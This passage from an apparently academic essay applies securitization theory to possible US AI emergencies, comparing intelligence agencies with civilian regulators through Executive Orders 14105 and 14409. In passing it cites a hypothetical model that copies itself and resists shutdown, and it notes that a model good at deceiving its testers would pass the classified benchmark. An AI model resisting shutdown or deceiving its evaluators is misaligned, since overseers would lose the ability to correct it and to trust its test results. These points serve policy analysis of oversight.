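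Salter also studied Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon program to search huge databases for signs of terrorism. According to the INSS article, the defense secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all supported it, but the Senate rejected it in 2003. Salter counts the Senate as a popular audience. But senators could stop the program because they vote on its funding, and an equally hostile public without that vote could not have stopped it. Wertman and Kaunert similarly object that the whole scheme helps a speaker work out how to address each audience but does not explain why some audiences can stop a measure by refusing it and others cannot.

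*Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (Roe 2008) centers on formal power and divides securitization into two stages. In the *stage of identification*, people come to agree that something is a security matter, and the public's moral support is valuable. In the *stage of mobilization*, somebody has to agree to extraordinary means, and parliament's formal support matters more. Roe's case is Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. As Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka summarize it, Tony Blair won the vote in Parliament without the public's moral support, and Britain went to war.

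By contrast, LSE Blogs' *British political identity and Iraq* argues that Blair's government spent a year rebuilding its case around the nature of Saddam Hussein's regime, and that this persuaded both the public and members of Parliament. The two readings may describe different months, since British support for the war rose once the fighting began.

The law did not require Blair to hold a vote, because a British prime minister could send troops to war on the Crown's authority alone. James Strong's book *Public Opinion, Legitimacy and Tony Blair’s War in Iraq* recounts that Blair felt forced to give members of Parliament the chance to veto the invasion. David Cameron followed his example, and in August 2013 Parliament voted against intervening in Syria, the first such defeat for a government since 1782. So moral support may matter more than Roe's two stages suggest, because a leader who lacks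 it may feel he has to ask for formal support that the law doesn't require.

Formal support can also rest on poor information. Strong (2017) argues that Blair and his ministers did not lie about what they believed, but that their beliefs were wrong and they failed to publicize how weak the evidence was. Members of Parliament therefore authorized a war over a danger they could not assess. Legislators judging a claim about an unreleased AI model would be in much the same position.

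Wertman and Kaunert propose that two kinds of audience count. A body is a *legal audience* if the state's rules make it one, and a *political audience* if the securitizing actor or the body itself believes its agreement is necessary. On this distinction, the House of Commons was a political audience in 2003 and has since moved some way toward being a legal one.

### Who would have to accept an American declaration

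Congress does not vote before a declaration takes effect, so the formal support in Roe's second stage comes from the earlier Congresses that passed the statutes a declaration activates. Those Congresses are what Balzacq and his colleagues call the *enabling audience*, the one that empowers somebody to act. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for modern declarations, dates from 1977. Its supporters had no opinion about AI, but they agreed that a future president could decide which foreign threats were serious enough to justify an emergency.

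This acceptance is strange because Congress gave it in 1977, before anyone had made the claim about AI. Blair had to describe a particular danger to the people who were about to vote on it, and they could have said no. Today's Congress can only object afterwards, with a resolution that the president can veto. If it does nothing, the emergency goes ahead, and an observer can't tell whether members agree, disagree or haven't noticed.

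After declaring an emergency, a president would still need other people's cooperation, starting with that of officials. A declaration does little until officials write rules, hire staff and decide which companies to investigate. They are supposed to carry out lawful orders whether or not they believe in the threat, but those who doubt it can act very slowly. Wæver's account of 1989 describes the extreme case, in which the leaders of a whole system lost confidence in the call for order.

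Companies can comply, look for loopholes or sue, and if they sue, the courts become an audience too. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, citing the Korean War and the national emergency he had declared in 1950. The steel companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize the mills. Judges usually let the president decide whether a threat is serious and ask only whether a statute or the Constitution permits his response, so the justices did not need to decide whether communism was dangerous. A court could likewise fully accept a president's claim that AI is a threat and still strike down the emergency measure.

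Voters have no formal role in turning the claim into emergency measures. They have influence because members of Congress and presidents want their votes, but that influence is slow and much weaker in a president's second term.

When one person can declare an emergency, securitization theory adds little to our understanding of the declaration itself, which the president's beliefs, advisers and lawyers explain well enough. The theory is more useful for explaining what comes before and after, such as why a president might ask for a vote he doesn't need, or why officials pursue one emergency energetically and let another become a formality. But if an analyst can wait to see who obstructed a declaration and then call them the audience, no outcome could count against the theory. The INSS article warns that a list of possible audiences can become a "bottomless pit". To test the theory on an AI emergency,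 an analyst would have to say beforehand whose refusal would stop it. The best candidates are the courts and the officials who would enforce the measures.

### What Americans accept about AI

Evidence about public opinion is easier to find. Giella reports a Politico poll in which about two out of three Americans said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. She also cites Gallup polling in which 70 percent opposed building AI data centers in their area, and nearly half were "strongly opposed". She doesn't give the full questions, sample sizes or dates, so the numbers are hard to compare with other polls.

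The Politico result is still striking, because it concerns the threat to survival that the Copenhagen School requires, and many people evidently don't dismiss the idea. But "at least moderate" covers both someone who is mildly uneasy and someone who expects to die, and a respondent could choose it while thinking about her grandchildren's lifetime. In Roe's terms, the poll measures identification. It gives little evidence of whether people think the danger is close, and none of what they would let the government do.

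Gallup asked about data centers near people's homes. A respondent may oppose one because of electricity prices, noise or water use without having any view about superintelligence. The same applies to voters in the November midterms, who, according to Giella, passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development. Sanders called this "an unmistakable message". The votes are better evidence than a poll because they had consequences, and they show that many people want limits on the industry. But voters imposed those limits through the ballot, which is very far from emergency government.

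Polls also can't show whether warnings like Sanders's change anyone's mind. Testing that requires an experiment in which randomly chosen groups see different messages. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm to society, or beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms, although some critics of existential warnings had feared they would. Throughout, participants worried much more about the immediate harms.

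This suggests that a warning about extinction can help with identification and does Sanders no harm when he makes it alongside his points about jobs and privacy, though those points may matter more. The experiments are a limited guide to 2026. Survey participants read headlines without a rebuttal, whereas the Cato Institute answered Sanders's speech, and Hoes and Gilardi published before the year's incidents with AI agents. Most importantly, the experiments measured concern, and a person can be very concerned and still not want the president to have more power.

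Support for regulation has the same limitation. Someone who wants mandatory testing is asking for a rule that Congress debates, an agency applies and a company can contest. Emergency powers would let the president choose the measures. A Democrat who wants strict AI laws may be horrified by the idea of Donald Trump deciding which laboratories can operate, and a Republican might have felt the same about Joe Biden. Sanders himself uses the word "emergency" while asking for a regulator. In Salter's Canadian case, the relevant audience fully accepted that there was a threat but still refused to grant the powers. A useful poll would ask whether the president should be able, without a vote in Congress, to order a company to stop training a model, and would ask this about presidents of both parties.

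### Executive Order 14105

The existing emergency that covers AI has attracted far less attention than Sanders's speech. President Biden declared it on 9 August 2023, in Executive Order 14105. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (Federal Register, 2025) restates his finding that advances by *countries of concern* in sensitive technologies critical for their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities posed an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security. The order named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern, and it named three fields: semiconductors, quantum information technologies and AI.

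The finding includes American investment because of the intangible benefits that often accompany it and help companies succeed, which a 2024 notice mentions (reprinted in Falls Church News-Press, 2024). An experienced investor may bring contacts, managerial advice and a reputation that attracts other investors. Biden concluded that Americans risked making the threat worse by helping Chinese companies in these fields.

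His statutory basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block or regulate many kinds of transaction once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. That condition fits a worry about China's progress, but it fits much less well with the fear that an American company will lose control of a system it built in California. A president who wanted to act on Sanders's main concern would therefore have to look for powers elsewhere.

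Biden told the Treasury to write the rules, and they took effect on 2 January 2025, almost seventeen months after he declared the emergency. They forbid some investments and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. For AI, which rule applies depends partly on what the system is for and partly on how much computation was used to train it. Americans may not, for example, invest in a Chinese company developing AI exclusively for military use, or in one developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If the model is trained with more than 10²³ operations but no more than 10²⁵, they generally have to notify the Treasury. The Treasury does not approve deals in advance, so investors have to work out which rule applies. Anyone who willfully violates rules under the 1977 Act faces up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum that Sanders and Casar propose for violating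 their ban.

The emergency is still in force. Trump continued it in August 2025 and again on 3 August 2026, as the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026) records. He continued it the second time even though Congress had given controls on outbound investment a basis in ordinary statute in December 2025, as part of the annual defense authorization act.

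In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump says he revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". That attempt included Biden's broad AI order of October 2023, which rested partly on emergency powers. Biden did not declare a new emergency for the order. The title of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* shows that he sent it to Congress as an additional step under an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. The emergency powers supported a plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models. A president who wants emergency powers over some foreign uses of AI may therefore not need to declare a new emergency, because he can add a measure to an existing one.

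Sanders said in his speech that humanity might not survive, but the speech didn't require anyone to do anything differently. Biden's order contains no claim about survival and no point of no return. Its strongest words, "unusual and extraordinary threat", are required by the 1977 Act, and presidents use them for subjects as different as China's computer chips and foreign interference in elections. Yet investors have to obey the rules that followed the order. Sanders's claim fits the form of a securitizing move much better, but Biden's achieved far more, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the claim produces the powers.

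### Emergencies as routine

Several dozen national emergencies are in force at once in the United States, most of them supporting economic sanctions. Presidents renew them year after year. On 31 August 2026 Trump continued a 2018 emergency over foreign interference in American elections (Federal Register, 2026). In May he had continued one he declared in 2019 over foreign communications technology (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Securing the Information*, 2026), and in March he had continued Obama's cyber emergency (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). The website carrying the March notice recorded 69 views of it during public inspection, the stage before official publication.

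Some of these emergencies have little to do with a sudden danger. The Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) concerns an emergency that President George W. Bush declared in August 2001. The declared threat to national security related to the expiration of the Export Administration Act, and Bush used emergency powers to keep export controls in force. Congress passed a new export control law in 2018, but the emergency continued because some older sanctions provisions still depended on it.

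A skeptic could argue that people on both sides of the AI debate take the word "emergency" too seriously. If presidents use declarations to fill gaps in export law, one more for AI would hardly suspend normal politics. This argument has considerable merit. The emergency declaration in Executive Order 14105 led to paperwork and legal compliance work, not soldiers at data centers.

But the skeptic is describing how presidents usually use these powers, and the next president may use them differently. Truman tried to take over the steel mills more than a year after he declared an emergency in 1950. Routine use also removes some of the protection that the Copenhagen School expected from the audience. A president who has to frighten people before he can act will sometimes fail, as the communist leaders did in 1989. If declaring an emergency is routine, he doesn't have to frighten anyone, and reporters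 may not look closely at which statutes he has listed.

### Whether success requires extraordinary measures

If an emergency can be routine, it becomes unclear when a securitization has succeeded. The 1998 book gives two answers. On one page it requires only that the argument for an emergency measure gain acceptance, not that anyone adopt one. On the next it lists emergency action among the components of a successful securitization. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, compares these passages and argues that the theory should drop the requirement of extraordinary measures.

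The Copenhagen School's idea of an exception resembles that of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, for whom the ruler decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. Floyd thinks that few securitizations in democracies work like this. American law lets a president decide whether there is an emergency but only partly decide the response. She counts a measure in a liberal democracy as exceptional if legislators pass a new law that would be permissible only because of the threat, if the government receives emergency powers, or if it uses existing security agencies or emergency laws on an issue they had not dealt with before. Biden's order was exceptional by this standard because it applied a law from 1977 to a new problem. Sanders's ban probably would be too, even though Congress would pass it in the normal way.

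Governments often respond to what they call a security threat with measures that are not exceptional in any of these ways. Scholars have found this in migration, climate and counterterrorism policy, and some conclude that such cases belong in another category. Olaf Corry uses the word *riskification* for permanent programs that make a society less vulnerable, as opposed to emergency action against an enemy. The Treasury's investment rules would fit that description quite well. Floyd objects that reclassifying these cases lets scholars overrule the people they study. If security is what people make of it, as the Copenhagen School says, then officials who believe they are carrying out security policy are doing so, even if the policy is routine.

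Floyd therefore proposes three conditions for a successful securitization: someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or someone acting on their instructions then changes their behavior, and the actor justifies the change by referring to the threat. A securitization can succeed in this sense without making anyone safer, and Floyd accepts that it may mainly benefit the person who carried it out. A president who declared an AI emergency and used it to help a favored company would still have securitized AI.

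She doesn't require an audience to agree. In her view, a securitizing move is a promise to protect someone, a warning to an aggressor, or both, and the audience is whoever receives the promise or the warning. Their response only sometimes affects what happens. The government may go ahead even if the people it promises to protect say they feel perfectly safe.

Floyd also reserves the term "securitizing move" for those who can act on the threat themselves or instruct others to. Everyone else can only make a "securitizing request". Sanders's speech is a request, since he can neither pass a law alone nor give orders to an agency. If Congress or the president acted on his claim, they would be the securitizing actors, and the audience would be the people they promised to protect.

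| Test of success | Sanders's speech | Executive Order 14105 |
|---|---|---|
| **An audience accepts a threat to survival** (1998 book) | Partly: many Americans see some risk to humanity, but Congress has not acted | Doubtful: Biden claimed a threat to national security, not to survival |
| **A body with formal power authorizes the means** (Roe) | No | Yes, but in 1977 and for foreign threats in general |
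| **The actor receives new or emergency powers** (Salter) | No | Yes |
| **The actor responds and cites the threat as the reason** (Floyd) | No, since he can only make a request | Yes |

Floyd's test is the easiest to apply, and it handles American declarations better than the others because it doesn't require searching for an audience that may never have been consulted. She acknowledges that without a requirement of exceptional measures, securitization may become impossible to tell apart from ordinary politics, but replies that this troubles only scholars who think they understand security better than its practitioners. Her reply seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. A government may have good reason to describe a sweeping new power as routine, or a modest subsidy as vital to national security, and an outside standard lets people notice when the description doesn't fit the measure. Wertman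 and Kaunert also reject her position on the audience, and side with critics who think she reads the Copenhagen School selectively.

Floyd's definition also has an odd result when a threat of emergency powers works. Suppose a president warned AI companies that he would declare an emergency unless they stopped training their largest models, and they stopped. By her definition the securitization would have failed, because he never acted on the warning. Yet he would have stopped the training without a declaration, a statute or a rule that anyone could challenge in court.

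## Why the identity of the declaring body could matter

Only the president can declare a national emergency, but a president can't test an AI model himself and has to rely on someone else's finding that it is dangerous. That finding could come from the National Security Agency (NSA), the military intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, or from a civilian regulator that treats the model as an unsafe product. The *declaring body* is the office that makes or certifies the finding, even if the president signs the declaration. His signature has the same legal effect whichever body it is, so the body's identity can matter only if it changes what the president hears or what officials do afterwards.

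### Detecting, declaring and carrying out

In a national emergency, different people usually detect the danger, decide that it amounts to an emergency, and carry out the measures. Under Executive Order 14105, for example, Biden made the finding about Chinese technology and the Treasury wrote the rules. People often talk as if one body does all three jobs. Sanders's comparison with restaurants encourages this, because a health department inspects the kitchen, decides that it is unsafe and closes it.

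The first people to detect a danger from AI may not work for the government. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that lets a new model do much of its research until the model can copy itself and resist being shut down. Some employees are worried but don't know whom to tell. To improve detection, Wasil and his co-authors recommend regular government interviews with company staff, a hotline with trained experts, and auditors who work inside the companies. To improve the response, they recommend plans and drills, and suggest "red-lines" or triggers that specify when officials should activate a plan. Whoever writes those triggers would decide in advance much of what counts as an emergency.

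Giving several of these jobs to one body is risky, because a body that receives money and powers to fight a danger has a reason to find one. Dividing the jobs reduces that temptation, but offices may fail to share information, and each may assume that another is handling the problem. A draft executive order of May 2026 divided the work among several agencies. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that the NSA would have evaluated models in secret, the Treasury would have arranged for AI companies to share information with defenders of critical infrastructure, and several other agencies would have helped decide which models to cover. None of this amounts to declaring a national emergency, but a president considering one would probably have started from the NSA's results.

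### Standing, routine and procedure

The Copenhagen School counts the speaker's standing among the conditions that help a securitizing move succeed. Intelligence officials can claim to know more than they are allowed to reveal, and many listeners will believe them, whereas a civilian regulator usually has to show its evidence. But Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note in *'Securitization' revisited* that the theory sometimes confuses the power to name a threat with the power to deal with it. The NSA, for example, might convince Congress that a model is dangerous without having any authority to take it off the market.

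Didier Bigo and the scholars around him, often called the Paris School, study how issues become security issues through the daily work of security professionals such as police, border guards and intelligence officers. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), an essay Bigo co-wrote, agrees with the Copenhagen School that people make something a security issue through a social process, but objects that the school concentrates on what politicians say. An analyst who decides which patterns a computer should flag also helps define what counts as a threat, and doesn't need to give a speech or win over an audience to do so.

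Bigo argues that these professionals have combined migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking into a single security problem, which he calls a "security continuum." The issues may well be linked, but once the same officials handle all of them with the same tools, other ways of understanding them, such as in terms of social inequality, are overlooked. If an intelligence agency took over AI testing, a model's dangerous mistake could end up in the same category as espionage only because the same people worked on both.

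This research also gives a reason to doubt that a civilian body would keep a civilian outlook. Balzacq found that as the European Union connected its databases on internal and external security, some of the officials who used them came to see themselves as security professionals. The staff of a civilian regulator might change in the same way if they spent their days reading intelligence files. However, much of the Paris School's evidence concerns policing and migration, where officials often have power over people who can do little to resist. AI companies can resist more easily because they have lawyers, lobbyists and more technical knowledge than the officials who would oversee them.

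Research on organizations suggests something similar. Allison (1968) argued in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that a government is a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors rather than a single rational decision-maker. Each organization has standard procedures, and in a crisis its leaders mostly choose among things it already knows how to do. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted a small, precise air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Air Force could not guarantee that this would destroy all the missiles, and the option grew into an attack of at least 500 sorties. On Allison's view, an agency's current activities are the best guide to how it would respond to a dangerous AI model.

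Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, accept that routines matter but deny that they make behavior simple or predictable. Chess has only six kinds of piece, yet nobody could exhaust the possible games. They also discuss Tit for Tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. The same rule produces lasting cooperation with one opponent and lasting conflict with another. An agency that followed it would be gentle with a cooperative AI company and harsh with a defiant one, so its actions would depend more on the company's behavior than on which agency it was. Allison's theory is probably a better guide to an agency's first move than to its later ones. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that the 1999 revision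 of Allison's book, written with Philip Zelikow, still does not resolve some of the conceptual problems.

### Five channels

If the identity of the declaring body matters, five channels seem most important: how the body defines the threat, what it keeps secret, which powers it can readily use, who oversees it, and what it would accept as the end of the emergency. For each, we can say in advance what evidence would count against the expected effect.

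**How the threat is defined.** Staff at an intelligence agency would probably first ask who might use the model against the United States. A national security memorandum that Trump issued in June 2026 fits this expectation. It told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, which treats the model as an asset that someone might steal (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). A civilian regulator would be more likely to ask whether the model is safe to use and whether the company tested it properly, which would also cover unintended harm. Bigo argues that policies of fear rest on suspicion of particular categories of people, which officials turn into "lists of persons of interest". A security agency might similarly list suspicious users, while a regulator would list faults in the model. The expectation would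 be wrong if the security agency put as much effort into accidents as into adversaries, or if the regulator mostly looked for spies.

The identity of the declaring body could affect what is kept secret. An intelligence agency would normally classify its results, with good reason, since a published test can show attackers which weaknesses the government is able to detect. A regulator would normally publish its findings and withhold only the details that would help an attacker. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes an order of June 2026 that follows the intelligence model. The benchmark for identifying models with advanced cyber capabilities is classified, and the NSA's director decides which models meet it. Hickok warns that even many cybersecurity professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure will not know the results.

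A civilian regulator that kept equally quiet would count against the expectation, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit in the Commerce Department, is a partial example. CAISI used to publish its assessments of AI models, but Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials told it to stop while they carried out the June order. CAISI remained a civilian body, so being civilian did not guarantee openness. But one of the officials who gave the instruction had been pushing for security to play a bigger role in testing, which suggests that the security outlook can affect a civilian body from outside.

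The identity of the declaring body could matter because it affects which powers are immediately available. The NSA can study a model, look for signs that foreign hackers are using it, and warn people who have security clearances. It can't fine an AI company or order it to change its product. A civilian regulator could do both if Congress gave it the authority, but it couldn't monitor a foreign military's communications. The regulator that Sanders and Casar propose doesn't exist yet. Gioino notes that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January, though a president could still veto the bill. Until Congress creates such a regulator, a president may turn to a security agency simply because it already has staff and equipment. The difference in powers would matter little if both kinds of body took the same first steps or quickly borrowed each other's powers.

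The identity of the declaring body affects who oversees it. A regulator normally has to give reasons that companies can challenge in court and journalists can read. Congress oversees intelligence agencies mainly through committees that meet in private. Hickok points out that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The order also provides no way to get the benchmarking criteria or results through freedom of information requests. A security agency's mistakes are therefore likely to last longer, because fewer people can notice them. Evidence that closed committees correct such mistakes as quickly as courts correct a regulator's would count against this prediction. But secrecy would also hide the mistakes, so a clean record could mean that the agency made few or that nobody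 found out.

The identity of the declaring body could affect when the emergency ends. A regulator can set a condition in advance, such as a model passing a specified test, and lift its restrictions when the company meets it. A security agency would find this harder, because it usually asks whether an adversary could still do harm, and the answer is nearly always yes. An official who ends the emergency too early will be blamed for any attack that follows, while hardly anyone will blame her for prolonging it. Balzacq and Bigo add that formally ending an emergency may not undo its effects. They argue that when governments use soldiers against terrorism at home, the jobs of soldiers and police officers change, and the distinction between criminals and enemies becomes less clear.

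But civilian bodies can also prolong emergencies, as the long-running one over export controls shows. A security agency that published its exit conditions and gave up its powers once they were met would count against the expectation. So would a regulator that kept a model off the market long after the model had passed every test.

### An illustration: a model that can attack infrastructure

An invented case can illustrate the five channels, though it isn't evidence for them. Suppose tests show that a widely used AI model can break into the control systems of power plants and waterworks without human direction. It hasn't attacked anything yet. In one version, the test report goes to the NSA, and in the other it goes to a civilian regulator that Congress has authorized to restrict dangerous models. The report, the company and the president are the same in both.

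On the first day, the NSA classifies the report. It privately asks the company to limit what the model can do, warns utility staff who have clearances, and starts looking for foreign hackers who may already be using it. The public keeps using the model, unaware of the danger. If the regulator responds instead, it also warns the utilities, but it publicly orders the company to switch off the features that let the model act on other computers. Attackers everywhere can then learn what the model can do, and hospitals and businesses that rely on those features are suddenly disrupted. The NSA's approach is probably safer if the company can fix the problem within hours, but a slower fix leaves people running a dangerous program without being able to protect themselves.

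By the end of the first month, the NSA has reproduced the attack and helped the largest utilities repair their systems. A small waterworks with no cleared staff may still be waiting for details. NSA analysts have also found foreign hackers interested in the model, which may give the president the foreign threat he needs to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He declares an emergency and restricts foreign access. The regulator's report describes a defect in an American company's product, which would be a much weaker basis for using the Act. So how a body defines the threat can affect which powers the president can use.

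During the month, the regulator sends inspectors to the company and asks independent laboratories to repeat the tests. The company sues, arguing that the tests were unrealistic, and a judge hears evidence from both sides. This takes time, and in the meantime the company may win permission to restore the features. But other AI companies read the published findings and discover that their own models have the same problem.

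After a year, the NSA has a permanent program for testing models, and the emergency is due for renewal. The original model is now safe, but a foreign company has released one that can do the same thing, so the NSA recommends renewal. The regulator has fined the company, allowed the repaired model back and proposed a rule requiring similar tests before release. That rule can continue without an emergency. It could still fail, because companies may lobby to weaken the test, or the models may improve until the test no longer detects what matters.

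The two versions start with some of the same steps but diverge over the year. The example would look different if the regulator were worse or the intelligence agency more open. For example, a regulator that took three weeks to approve its first warning could do far more harm than a secretive agency that called every utility within an hour.

### Whether the body is really the cause

The kind of threat might determine both which body takes charge of an emergency and what that body does. Governments tend to assign foreign hacking to intelligence agencies and contaminated food to health inspectors. So even if a study of real emergencies found that security agencies had acted more secretly than civilian regulators, it wouldn't prove that the agencies caused the secrecy.

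This explanation works well when everyone agrees what kind of threat they face, but they don't agree about AI. In May 2026, powerful new models had raised fears of cyberattacks, and the draft executive order assigned the NSA to evaluate models in secret. Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw (2026) reported in *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount* that advocates for the tech industry wanted CAISI to play a leading role. Both proposals concerned the same models, so the threat alone didn't determine who should be in charge. A better test of whether the body matters would compare two countries that made different kinds of body responsible for the same danger.

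Statutes provide another explanation, because a president has the same list of emergency powers whoever advises him. This is a serious objection to the channel about powers, at least for measures that require an emergency, but it is less convincing for the other channels because statutes leave officials a lot of discretion. The 1977 Act didn't require the Treasury to distinguish between AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, and the National Emergencies Act doesn't specify how much of the evidence the public should see. If different bodies used the same statute and produced similar rules, disclosures and exit conditions, the statute would be the better explanation.

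The president can also override both bodies. Trump postponed the May order hours before its planned announcement, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that his adviser David Sacks had persuaded him in a last-minute call, which surprised and displeased senior officials who had supported the order. A White House team had spent months negotiating over it. The civilian side is no better protected. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that by November, staff at the Commerce Department's testing center were answering informally to a White House office. The center, now under a new name, also had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which probably did not help it resist pressure.

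The identity of the declaring body could matter because presidents don't always get their way, and how easily they can override a body depends partly on what kind of body it is. When a regulator has published a finding that a model can attack the power grid, a president who ignores it has to explain why, and he will look terrible if the attack happens. If the finding is classified, he can ignore it without anyone outside the government knowing it existed. So the secrecy that protects an agency's evidence from attackers also makes the agency easier to overrule.

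The hardest explanation to rule out is *selection*, since leaders may pick the body that will give the answer they want. A president who already wants a fast, secret response will choose the NSA, and the response will be fast and secret. The NSA would not deserve all the credit or blame for that, just as many deaths at a hospital that treats the sickest patients don't prove that the hospital is dangerous. People did try to influence the choice of body in the struggle over AI testing. OpenAI argued for strengthening CAISI, while officials who wanted more attention to security pushed for other arrangements.

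Because the declaring body is chosen deliberately, its effect can look larger than it is, but the choice also gives some reason to think that the effect is real. If the NSA and a regulator would do exactly the same things, a president would gain little by choosing between them, and companies would have less reason to lobby over the choice. The people involved could be mistaken, or they could be fighting over budgets and prestige. Their behavior suggests that they expect a difference but doesn't establish its size.

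To separate the body's effect from selection, a researcher would look for cases in which nobody chose the body to suit the danger. A statute may have assigned the job long before the danger appeared, or a government may have moved responsibility between bodies for an unrelated reason, such as a budget cut, while the danger and the leaders stayed the same. Such cases are uncommon, and there may be none yet for AI. An experiment would be easier. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular emergency drills, in which the government could give identical evidence to a team from a security agency and a team from a civilian regulator. It could then compare what each team would publish, which measures each would request and when each would stop. A drill leaves out the lawsuits, the frightened public and the late call to the president, so the results would show more about the agencies' habits than about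 what would happen in a real emergency.

Even if a president picks a body purely for its answer on whether AI is an emergency, that body can have effects he didn't choose. It hires staff, classifies files and gets used to being in charge, and the next president inherits all of this along with the emergency. If the next president wants a different answer, he will first have to ask the agency his predecessor selected.

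## What security agencies and civilian regulators have done about AI

Several governments have already decided who should judge advanced AI, and their choices allow a rough check on whether security agencies and civilian regulators behave as differently as the five channels imply. The bodies can be compared by what they count as a threat, what they publish, what they can force companies to do and what they have done so far. Few are purely security agencies or purely civilian regulators. An intelligence chief leads the American task force on AI, but one of his deputies runs a consumer protection agency, and Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a science ministry.

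### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, cites no emergency statute, only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the NSA sixty days to develop a classified set of tests for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model." Read literally, the order has the NSA's director set that threshold after consulting White House advisers, Pentagon officials and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Hickok takes it to mean that the director also decides which models meet the threshold. The Commerce Department, home of the government's civilian model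 testers, has a say in designing the tests but isn't among those the director must consult.

The order's provisions for AI developers are all voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive the model, and may help choose those partners. Because the 30 days are tied to the partners' early access, the government has no guaranteed waiting period before a public release. Nothing in the order may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. A company that never asks about its model does not violate the order, and the NSA may have to wait until the model is on sale to test it.

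The government also wants defenders to have some of the "covered frontier models" that worry it. CISA has to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate. The Treasury has to set up a clearinghouse that finds weaknesses in software and distributes repairs. If the clearinghouse works, this is better for a small waterworks than the secretive response imagined in the previous section, because the waterworks could receive a repair even if it never learns how the model scored.

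The order describes threats much as one would expect a security agency to. It mentions external threats, theft by adversaries, and criminals who use AI to break into computers, and it requires the attorney general to make those criminals a priority. It doesn't mention AI systems that act in ways their makers did not intend. The word "safety" never appears, and "risk" appears only in "insider-risk," the danger that someone with authorized access will misuse it. The benchmark could still catch a model that is dangerous by accident, since a model's hacking ability is the same whoever uses it. But a model that was poor at hacking and good at deceiving its testers would pass.

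Trump's postponement of the signing in May seems to have changed little in the order's text. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final version as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Floyd would probably count the order as exceptional because it gives an existing security agency a new subject to deal with, even though it restricts nobody.

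The threshold is secret, which raises a problem that *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces back to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr wanted experts to measure a risk and a democratic society to decide how much of it to accept. Technification blurs that division. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a figure that anyone could dispute. Under the June order, officials take the measurements and choose the threshold, and the public sees neither. Less depends on this threshold than on Starr's, because it determines which companies the government would like to work with, and a model above it can still be sold. But if Congress later attached legal duties to the label, those duties would depend on a number that most of its members had never seen.

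### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its legal basis is thin. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that an executive order of 29 September directed its formation, but the full text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* does not mention the Force. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and gives the president's science adviser sixty days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The Force comes from a social media post that, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, did not indicate its authority. Most of what is known about its task comes from press reports of its charter.

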